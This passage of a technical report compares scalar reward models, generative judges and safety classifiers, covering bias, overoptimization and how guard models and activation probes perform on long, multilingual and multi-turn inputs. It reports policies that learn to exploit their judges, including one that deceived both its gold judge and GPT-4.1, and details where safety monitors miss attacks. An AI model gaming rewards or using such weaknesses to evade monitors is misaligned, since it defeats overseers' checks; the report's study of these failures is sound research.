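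When the paraphrases switched between describing the action and describing the goal, this share was 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the steadiest of the general-purpose models. For two smaller models trained specifically to score robot behaviour, it was 9% and 11%. Larger general-purpose models were no steadier than smaller ones in the same family. Turning on reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a large Qwen model less steady, but made GPT-5.1 steadier.

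This comparison is between models with task-specific training and models without it, not between scalar models and judges. It is relevant here mainly because it shows that using a stronger general model or adding a reasoning step does not reliably fix sensitivity to wording. The instability also affects which recordings a model picks. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same average error, but when each picked the best of 20 recordings, Gemini's picks had an average true progress of 3.2, the same as random choice, while Claude's averaged 4.0.

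Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty on differences between paraphrases, and its share of contradictory ratings fell from 20% to 6%. A dedicated model of the same size was already at only 9%, so ordinary training on robot recordings may account for much of the improvement.

### Position, length and a model's own outputs

A scalar reward model scores each response alone, so its ranking can't depend on which one comes first. A judge that reads two responses together often favours one position. The GRAM judge reduces this bias by comparing a response $y$ with a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ in both orders:

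$$r(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(\text{A} \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}}) + p(\text{B} \mid x, y_{\text{ref}}, y)\,\big]$$

Suppose the judge prefers $y$ with probability 0.8 when $y$ comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a mild preference for $y$. For a judge that always picks the first response, the average is 0.5 for every response, so averaging removes the position bias but doesn't show which response is better.

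The storytelling data give a rough idea of how large position bias can be. Li and colleagues asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to judge more than 4,000 pairs of stories in both orders, and kept only the pairs where it agreed with the screenwriters both times. That left about 1,400 pairs, or 35%. If Gemini's accuracy on the original pairs was 60%, as on the test set, its verdict must have changed with the order on about half of the original pairs. Some of those changes may be random variation between runs, and stories are unusually hard to judge.

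Length and formatting affect both kinds of model. RM-Bench has an "easy" version, in which the correct response is longer or more heavily formatted, and a "hard" version, in which the incorrect one is. The difference in accuracy between them indicates how much a model relies on style. In the HelpSteer3 experiments with English training data, the gap was 21 points for the scalar model and 18 for the judge. With multilingual data, it was 6.5 points for the scalar model and 15.6 for the judge. The training data evidently mattered a great deal for the scalar model, and writing an analysis didn't prevent the judge from favouring style.

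Mahan and colleagues give an example of this bias in an untrained judge. A user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response named two and the other named three in a full sentence. The untrained judge repeatedly praised the longer response for its detail and chose it. The trained judge also noted that the shorter response lacked detail, but chose it because the user had asked for two.

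Judges can also favour their own outputs. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer3 paper that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. A scalar model can learn the same preference from GPT-4's labels, so changing the reward model's format doesn't avoid the problem. The storytelling study used labels that several models agreed on, which should reduce any one model's favouritism but not tastes the models share.

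Strong judges can still be reliable despite these biases. Luo and colleagues had three language models and three human researchers judge 200 of the pairs on which the scalar models had disagreed. Each language model agreed with the human majority on 92.5% to 94.5% of them.

### Which part of the design helps?

A reasoning judge differs from a scalar reward model in up to five ways. It keeps the language model's original output layer, it reasons, it uses more compute, it may start from a stronger model, and it is often given two responses together. The studies vary different combinations of these factors.

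| Comparison | What differs | Effect outside the training distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues, "Yes" token against scalar | Output layer and loss | From −7 to +6 points |
| Wang and colleagues (GRAM), verdict-only against scalar | Output layer, two responses together, averaging over both orders | About +6 points on RewardBench |
| Mahan and colleagues, untrained model with and without reasoning | Reasoning | About +15 points on RewardBench |
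| Mahan and colleagues, 32 votes against one | Compute | About +4 points on RewardBench |
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3), judge with one analysis against scalar | Base model, output layer, reasoning, compute | From 0 to +6 points |

Changing only the output layer doesn't seem to help consistently. Razin and colleagues came closest to isolating its effect. Their "Yes"-token judge, which saw one response at a time, beat the scalar model under some shifts and lost to it under others.

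The GRAM result could therefore come from seeing both responses, which makes differences easier to notice. But Mahan and colleagues also tested PairRM, a reward model that reads both responses together and outputs scores rather than a verdict token. Their verdict-only judge beat it on RewardBench with the same base model. Perhaps the original output layer helps mainly when the task is a comparison, a kind of question that language models have often answered before. Training the same verdict-only judge on single responses and on pairs would test this.

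The evidence for reasoning is stronger. In the untrained comparison by Mahan and colleagues, where only the prompt differed, reasoning added about 15 points on both datasets. Some of that gain may come from voting, which helps more when the analyses vary. The baseline is also low, because a model not trained as a judge does badly when it has to answer immediately. Once both judges had been trained on chat preferences, reasoning added only three points. After training on mathematics and code, it added 16 points on reasoning questions. Reasoning can also help without a verdict token. Mahan and colleagues cite a hybrid model by Ankner and colleagues that benefited from writing a critique before scoring the response with a linear head.

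**Compute** is the easiest factor to isolate, because researchers can vary the number of votes without changing the model. In the HelpSteer3 experiments, 32 votes added between one and two points on RM-Bench and about four on JudgeBench. These studies didn't give the scalar model as much compute, for example by averaging many scalar models or using a much larger one. Their voting results therefore show how much a judge can gain from more compute, but not whether a scalar model would gain as much.

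## What happens when a policy is trained against the judge?

Policies learn to produce responses that their judge overrates, whether the judge outputs a number or writes a verdict. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor predictor of how severe this problem will be, and in several experiments, training against the more accurate judge produced the worse policy. Direct comparisons between scalar and generative rewards favour the generative ones, sometimes only slightly, but each also changed something besides the type of reward model.

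### How a rare error takes over

On a fixed test set, a judge's errors count in proportion to how often they occur, but training a policy against the judge makes the responses it overscores more common. Suppose a judge is reliable except for one unusual kind of bad response, which it scores one point above ordinary good responses, and suppose the reference model writes that kind once in 10,000 attempts. A test set of 1,000 responses would have a 90% chance of containing no example of it. But the best policy under the usual training goal weights the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the derivation of DPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point multiplies the odds of the bad kind by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The odds rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2.2 to 1, so the best policy writes it 69% of the time.

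Random errors do much less damage. If a checker accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

As long as $J$ is positive, training still pushes the policy in the right direction, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ 0.2. The model still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% without the flips, although a different model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another experiment, by Egashira and colleagues, the checker wrongly rewarded a particular word. The policy learned to use that word, and its share of correct answers fell from 86% to less than 1%.

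A judge's error rate also changes as the policy improves. One judge in the survey, working without reference answers, caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

### The course of overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the design with a proxy and a gold reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using scalar reward models. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero if all responses keep their original probabilities and grows as the probabilities change. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning followed the curve

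$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO). The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. A policy that reaches about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak has therefore lost everything it gained.

Larger policies gained less from this training but peaked at about the same KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence during training, a common safeguard, raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same curve fits DPO and related methods, so overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model.

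### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) applies the proxy and gold design to generative judges of creative writing. The data are pairs of Reddit stories on the same prompt, with the higher-voted story counted as the better one. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs as the gold judge. It answers without reasoning first, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then relabelled about 22,000 pairs, which the researchers used to train two proxy judges at each of several sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, one that answers directly and one that reasons first.

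The researchers trained the policies with online DPO. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the proxy judge compared them in both orders, and the pairs with a clear winner went into the DPO loss. The researchers saved sample stories every ten steps. The gold judge later compared these samples, and the researchers used the results to calculate an Elo rating for each stage of each policy. A lead of 400 Elo points means winning ten times as often as losing.

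The reasoning judge was more accurate than the verdict-only judge on the fixed data at every size. But when judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 Elo, compared with 961 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge. With that gap, the gold judge would prefer a story from the verdict-only judge's policy about 71% of the time. Between steps 320 and 460, the other policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

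The verdict-only judge gave the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. The gaps below come from a joint fit over all the runs, so the gap for the 4B pair differs slightly from the figures above.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of verdict-only over reasoning, peak gold Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
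| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the comparisons between stories. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different gap.

Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy, even when the judges share a design. They saved the 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300, although its test accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

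A larger judge helped the 4B policy, whose peak gold score rose from 1,488 with a 4B verdict-only judge to 1,719 with a 14B one. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked earlier than the 4B policy, at about step 130 rather than step 320. Perhaps a more capable policy finds the judge's errors sooner, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

Either reasoning or the training objective could have caused the gap between the two kinds of judge, because they differed in both. The verdict-only judges learned by ordinary next-token training. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares outputs within a group, which was also used to train the storytelling judge.

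The gold judge is also a learned model. It is from the same family as the proxies and gives its verdict without reasoning, so it may share some biases with the verdict-only proxies. Raychev and colleagues had another, larger Qwen3 model compare stories from the best policies in two settings, and it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, about half. In the 4B setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only side began with the same line, so stories evidently didn't need to vary to get high gold ratings. The trained judges were all generative. The study had no scalar reward model for comparison, so it can't show whether either kind of judge is more robust than a scalar model.

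*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) found a similar contrast in mathematics, where the judge decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. A rule-based checker accepted the answers it could match to the reference, and a small language model judged the rest. With an off-the-shelf reasoning judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. Fine-tuning the judge raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were also more likely to be correct. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge reached only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, its reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as assessed by GPT-4o, fell.

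xVerify, a judge that answers without reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Huang and colleagues call it discriminative, but in this report's terms it is a verdict-only generative judge. They suggest that written reasoning gives a policy more to exploit, because a response can influence the analysis before the judge reaches a verdict. xVerify had 3 billion parameters and different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either. Size probably doesn't explain the result, since a version with 0.5 billion parameters also resisted nearly all the manipulated answers in a separate test. Gupta and Joshi report that some generative judges have approved answers with no content.

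### When the policy fools the gold judge too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the 0-to-9 scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, which is an open-weight model that reasons before answering. Policies trained with verdict-only judges eventually earned almost the maximum score from their own judge while their gold scores fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned high scores from the gold judge as well.

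The researchers read the outputs of one of these high-scoring policies and found that it had learned to deceive the gold judge. Its outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, the judge in a widely used benchmark, where the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranked above Gemini 2.5 in creative writing. The gold score can reveal overoptimization only where the gold judge doesn't share the proxy's mistakes.

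The successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained the judges with reinforcement learning alone, policies overoptimized them as they had the verdict-only judges. Agreement with the gold judge on fixed data didn't predict this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9 with the imitation step and 85.1 without it. A 14B verdict-only judge scored 87.8, but policies trained against it still ended with low gold scores.

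The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and the policies trained against those judges also declined after their peak. In each study, the most successful proxy was the one built most like the gold judge. In one study both gave only a verdict, and in the other the proxy had copied the gold judge's reasoning. Errors shared by the proxy and the gold judge could therefore explain part of both results. Human ratings of the final policies would be a better test, because people are less likely to make the same errors.

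### Scalar and generative rewards in the same experiment

Very few experiments train policies against both a scalar reward model and a generative judge. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does so, using 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and mostly Chinese writing tasks. Its judge writes a critique of two responses and then scores both. The scalar model was more accurate than the judge on both of the paper's in-house sets of writing preferences, scoring 64.7% against 57.5% on one and 62.8% against 54.8% on the other.

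The scalar model nevertheless trained the worse policy. Some of that policy's responses turned into unreadable text, and it wrote about seven times as much text justifying its own answers as the judge-trained policy did. A separate reward model, whose scores agreed well with human ratings, scored the scalar-trained policy at 2.83 and the judge-trained policy at 3.84. A public writing benchmark instead scored the scalar-trained policy higher, at 8.87 against 8.29, so a developer relying on it would have missed the failure.

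This is the clearest case of a scalar reward failing where a generative one did not, but the two setups differed in other ways. The scalar model learned from 200,000 preference pairs and the judge from about 10,000 selected ones. The reinforcement learning methods also differed. With the judge, each response earned +1 or −1 depending on whether it beat another response from the same group, so no response could earn an extreme reward. When Jia and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from examples, the gap in scores shrank (3.93 against 3.69). In a human comparison of those two policies, the judge-trained one won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a difference that could easily be chance.

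Extreme rewards can harm training even when the reward models being compared have the same format. *SoliReward* (2025) compares two scalar reward models for generated video that have similar accuracy but produce video generators of different quality when used for training. The reward model that produced the worse generator gave widely varying scores to videos of similar quality, so a few outliers dominated the training.

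### Using a judge to rank instead of score

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *RRC* (ranking-based reward construction). They trained scalar models and reasoning judges from the same Llama models on the same 40,500 preference labels, although the judges also learned from human-written explanations. The judges were clearly better at ranking pairs of responses but barely better as rewards. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy scored 30.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after training with the scalar model and 31.4% after training with the judge.

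In this test, the judge compared each response with a reference response, and the reward was the probability of the judge's verdict token. Once a judge has written an analysis in favour of A, it is almost certain to answer "A", so the probability is close to 1 whether A is slightly or far better. GRPO can then amplify meaningless differences, because it divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If four responses all beat the reference, with probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.999 and 0.998, the division turns a difference of 0.001 into advantages of +1 and −1.

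The remedy is to use only the judge's rankings. In one version, the judge compares the policy's responses to a prompt with each other, and each response earns a reward proportional to its wins. If the verdicts are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method drops the verdicts with the fewest votes. In the other version, each response competes against a fixed set of responses from a reference policy. With 16 responses and 8 fixed opponents, this takes 128 comparisons, more than the 120 needed to compare all 16 responses with each other, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to save computation.

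The table shows results, as percentages, for the 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before responding. WildBench is another chat benchmark, and MATH-500 is a set of math problems.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Judge, verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Judge without reasoning, verdict probability | 35.1 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
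| Judge, wins against the other responses | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Judge, wins against fixed responses | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Judge, wins against fixed responses, 8 votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Language models grade the two chat benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues showed how far a policy can mislead such graders. The seven-point gain on MATH-500, where answers are right or wrong, is therefore reassuring. But the comparison doesn't include rankings based on a scalar model's scores. It shows that rankings are a better reward than verdict probabilities, but not that a generative judge is the best source of rankings. It also reports only final scores, not when the reward and true quality begin to diverge, so it provides little evidence about overoptimization.

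### A critic that keeps learning

Some reinforcement learning methods use a critic, which predicts how likely an unfinished response is to succeed. If the prediction drops after a step, that step was probably a mistake. The usual critic is discriminative and has a linear head. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a generative critic, GenAC, which reasons about the partial solution and then gives a score from 0 to 10. In tests on models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the generative critic's error fell as the model grew, while the discriminative critic's error stayed about the same.

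To test generalization, they trained both critics on one set of mathematics problems and measured the squared error of their predictions on others.

| Test problems | Shift, as the paper classes it | Discriminative critic | Generative critic | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (training distribution) | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20.3% |
| MATH-500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39.3% |
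| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 52.5% |
| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's relative advantage is larger on all three shifted datasets, and exceeds 50% on the AIME competition problems. But the discriminative critic's error is lower on AIME than on its training distribution, so the shift didn't make its predictions worse. AIME problems are hard for the 8-billion-parameter policy, so a critic can probably achieve a low error by predicting failure nearly every time. In absolute terms, the generative critic's lead is largest on MATH-500, where the shift is mild.

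The policy averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the generative critic and 50.4% with a discriminative critic. Training with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation per step. In this experiment, the critic kept learning from the policy's latest responses, and the reward came from checking the final answers. A policy has much less opportunity to exploit a critic that learns from its current mistakes than a judge that stays fixed while the policy changes.

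## Which kind suits safety classifiers and monitors?

Nearly all safety classifiers with a published design learn to predict a label from the text, which makes them discriminative in the statistical sense, even if they write their verdict in words. In practice, developers choose between a language model that writes a verdict, a classifier with a head that scores each token, and a small probe that reads another model's internal activity. Large verdict-writing models tend to perform best on unfamiliar inputs, but designs that need much less compute often do nearly as well, and the training data can matter more than the output format.

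### The designs in use

A guard model is a language model that judges whether a prompt or a response is safe. Meta released an early one, Llama Guard, in 2023. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, a category of harm. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a newer family with two versions. One version reads a safety policy and the conversation, then writes a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category. The other has classification heads on top of a language model and labels each token of a response as it appears. It flags a response only when it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial.

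gpt-oss-safeguard, the subject of OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), also writes a verdict, but it reasons first and applies whatever policy the operator supplies.

An activation probe is a much smaller classifier, often just a weighted sum of its inputs. Those inputs are hidden vectors that a deployed language model already computes while processing a conversation, so the probe doesn't need its own language model.

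Some classifiers score a response while it is still being written, but their training labels usually describe a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The Qwen Team addresses this by finding the first unsafe token. Several language models continue the response from each point, and a token counts as unsafe if the verdict-writing version flags at least 85% of the continuations and another model judges the text so far to be unsafe.

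In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues change the loss instead. They average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, and weight the loss there in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t}$. Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can give the shared opening a low score with little penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, so it is penalized heavily.

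The table places these designs on the two dimensions from the start of the report, with one likelihood-based system for comparison.

| System | Source of the score | What training rewards | What it models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard (verdict-writing) | Verdict token | Correct verdicts | $p(\text{verdict} \mid \text{text})$ |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Verdict after reasoning | Correct verdicts | $p(\text{reasoning, verdict} \mid \text{policy, text})$ |
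| Qwen3Guard (token-scoring) | Head on every token | Correct labels | $p(\text{label} \mid \text{text so far})$ |
| Activation probe | Small head on another model's activations | Correct labels | $p(\text{label} \mid \text{activations})$ |
| Detector of machine-written text | Likelihood of the text | Probable text | $p(\text{text})$ |

*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) explains that detectors of machine-written text often use the probabilities a language model assigns to it. Those probabilities measure how typical the text is of that model, not whether it is harmful. A recipe for a cake and a recipe for a poison can be equally predictable. To classify harm by likelihood, a developer would need one model of harmful text and another of harmless text, or a label-first model that covers both.

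No deployed safety classifier appears to work this way, although companies don't publish the design of every filter. The evidence also gives developers little reason to try it. Most evidence that likelihood-based classifiers resist shortcuts comes from domains other than text, as Kasa, Raavi and colleagues note, and the results on online comments conflict.

### New languages

Qwen3Guard has one version that writes its verdict and another that uses a classification head. Both come from the same model family in the same three sizes, so the comparison is fairly close. The table shows F1 scores, which reflect both missed cases and false alarms, for detecting harmful prompts in RTP-LX, a multilingual test set. Controversial cases count as unsafe.

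| Parameters | Version | English | Chinese | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Verdict-writing | 90.2 | 85.2 | 72.2 |
| 0.6B | Token-scoring | 91.1 | 80.3 | 61.5 |
| 4B | Verdict-writing | 91.6 | 88.4 | 79.8 |
| 4B | Token-scoring | 92.9 | 78.8 | 79.6 |
| 8B | Verdict-writing | 92.1 | 90.6 | 83.9 |
| 8B | Token-scoring | 92.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 |

The training data covers the 30 languages in the last column only thinly. In English, the smallest token-scoring model is slightly better than its verdict-writing counterpart, but in these languages it is almost 11 points worse. With 4 or 8 billion parameters, the gap is two points or less. The large gap in Chinese is harder to interpret, because Chinese is the most common language in the verdict-writing version's training data and the two versions' averages are within a point of each other on the report's other Chinese prompt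 tests.

The Qwen Team says the token-scoring version is less accurate because it has to judge unfinished text. This may be true for responses, but both versions read a prompt in full before judging it. The gap on prompts could instead arise because the verdict-writing version starts from a model that already follows instructions and reads a description of the safety policy with every prompt.

Writing a verdict doesn't guarantee robustness to new languages. WildGuard, an older verdict-writing model, scores 93.9 in English and 37.5 on the 30 other languages. PolyGuard, trained on many languages, scores 91.2 and 78.6. The difference between these two models is far larger than any between the two versions of Qwen3Guard.

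### A changed content policy

When an operator adopts a new content policy, the correct label for the same text changes. A classifier that learned the old labels perfectly will make mistakes, whether it models $p(y \mid x)$ or $p(x \mid y)$.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label is a partial remedy, because an operator can count texts with that label as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team found these texts by training pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and marking where the models disagreed. The 8-billion-parameter version that writes a verdict scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on Aegis, a test set with a strict policy. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The token-scoring version shows the same pattern with smaller differences, so the benefit doesn't depend on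 writing a verdict.

The report's headline average for the 8-billion-parameter verdict-writing model is 90.0 on English prompts, but this uses the better-scoring of its two modes on each test set. With one mode throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's 87.0. An operator who knows which policy applies can choose the mode in advance, but a real policy may differ from both modes in more than strictness.

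gpt-oss-safeguard can handle larger changes because it reads the policy at the time of use. OpenAI gave it several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the verdicts under all of them were right. The larger version, with 120 billion parameters, scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model from which OpenAI trained it. The low scores partly reflect the strict measure. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time.

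This flexibility is useful for new kinds of harm. OpenAI has published teenage safety policies as prompts, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. An operator can apply them without collecting labels or retraining a model. A probe or a classifier with a head would need labelled examples of each new category.

The advantage can disappear when labels are plentiful. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends the model mainly to developers who lack enough examples for a particular risk. OpenAI's tests don't show how many examples a conventional classifier would need to match the model under a new policy.

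### Longer inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens, where a harmful request came before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code.

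The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens, which works badly on long prompts with only a few harmful tokens. Suppose harmful tokens score +10 and ordinary ones −1. If 100 of a prompt's 200 tokens are harmful, the average is +4.5. If 100 of 900,000 are harmful, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution but causes false alarms. If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high by accident, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one such token. One probe that scored prompts this way flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

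The design that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages:

$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is a learned weight for how much that token counts. A short harmful passage can still largely determine its window's score, but a single odd token is less likely to cause an alarm. The probe combines ten sets of these scores and weights.

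The table compares several probes with Gemini models that received a prompt asking for a verdict. Figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 |
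| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 |

The attention probe and the selected probe miss about the same share of short attacks, but on long ones the attention probe misses 88% and the selected probe 3%. Both learned from short prompts with the same kind of labels, so the difference comes from how they combine the token scores. Training on long prompts also solves the problem, but it is 22 times as expensive. Writing a verdict doesn't guarantee that a model catches long attacks, since Flash-Lite writes one and misses more than half of them.

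In the multi-turn attacks, the user's intention becomes clear only over several messages. Gemini 2.5 Flash misses half as many of these attacks as the selected probe does, but it also flags more harmless conversations about security, 19.7% compared with 11.5%. Part of its advantage could therefore come from flagging more conversations overall. Kramár and colleagues tuned the probes' thresholds on validation data, whereas the Gemini models output a verdict directly, so the comparison doesn't hold the false alarm rate constant.

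### New subject matter

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with larger monitors on conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The test data came from six other sources, including medical notes, mental health conversations and requests involving software tools.

They tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, smaller language models fine-tuned with a linear head, and language models prompted without further training. The prompted monitors compared the likelihoods of two continuations, one that described the conversation as high-stakes and one that described it as low-stakes. This is still a discriminative method, because it uses the likelihood of a verdict given the text.

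The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The best probes averaged above 0.91 across the test sets, about the same as the medium-sized language models. The largest prompted models and a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama did best. A fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than the probes, and results for fine-tuned models varied a lot between training runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a head or a verdict generalizes better.

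The difference was larger at a low rate of false alarms. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%.

The probes had also learned shortcuts. One classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". McKenzie and colleagues had filtered their training data to remove examples that could be classified from a few telling words, but evidently some such patterns remained.

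Adding 32 labelled examples from the new settings noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the best prompted model. The researchers did not try this with the fine-tuned language models, which might have improved as much.

A probe may also generalize better when the model underneath it is larger. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a large model to answer "harmful" or "not". On unfamiliar prompts, it did about as well as a separate classifier that takes a quarter of the large model's computation. Fully trained classifiers with similar test performance had a much lower validation loss, which is measured on data like the training set, so the retrained layer generalized better than its own validation loss suggested. The researchers attribute this to the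 larger model underneath.

### When harmful cases are rare

Developers often train monitors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did with about 70,000 prompts. Harmful requests are far less common in real traffic, which changes what the monitor's probabilities mean.

Suppose such a monitor gives a conversation a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1, when half of all cases are harmful. If only one case in 10,000 is harmful, the odds before reading the text are 1 to 9,999 instead of 1 to 1, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. An operator who reviewed such alerts would find one harmful conversation in roughly 1,100.

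Developers can correct either kind of model for this with the prior-correction formula from the section on theory, if the original probabilities are accurate. The correction doesn't change which conversations look most suspicious, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold. The uncorrected score would have to exceed 99.99% for a conversation to be more likely harmful than not. Few monitors are likely to be accurate at such extreme values.

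The false-alarm rate is more informative than overall accuracy. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of the harmless ones produces about 10,000 false alarms. At the detection rates McKenzie and colleagues found, the probe would catch 43 of the 100 harmful conversations and the best language model 55. In both cases, about 99.5% of the alerts would be false. This is acceptable if an alert only triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the user.

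Kramár and colleagues weight a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they choose their threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that Anthropic's newest system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, or 500 exchanges per million. If 100 of those million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 flags would be false.

### What each design costs to run

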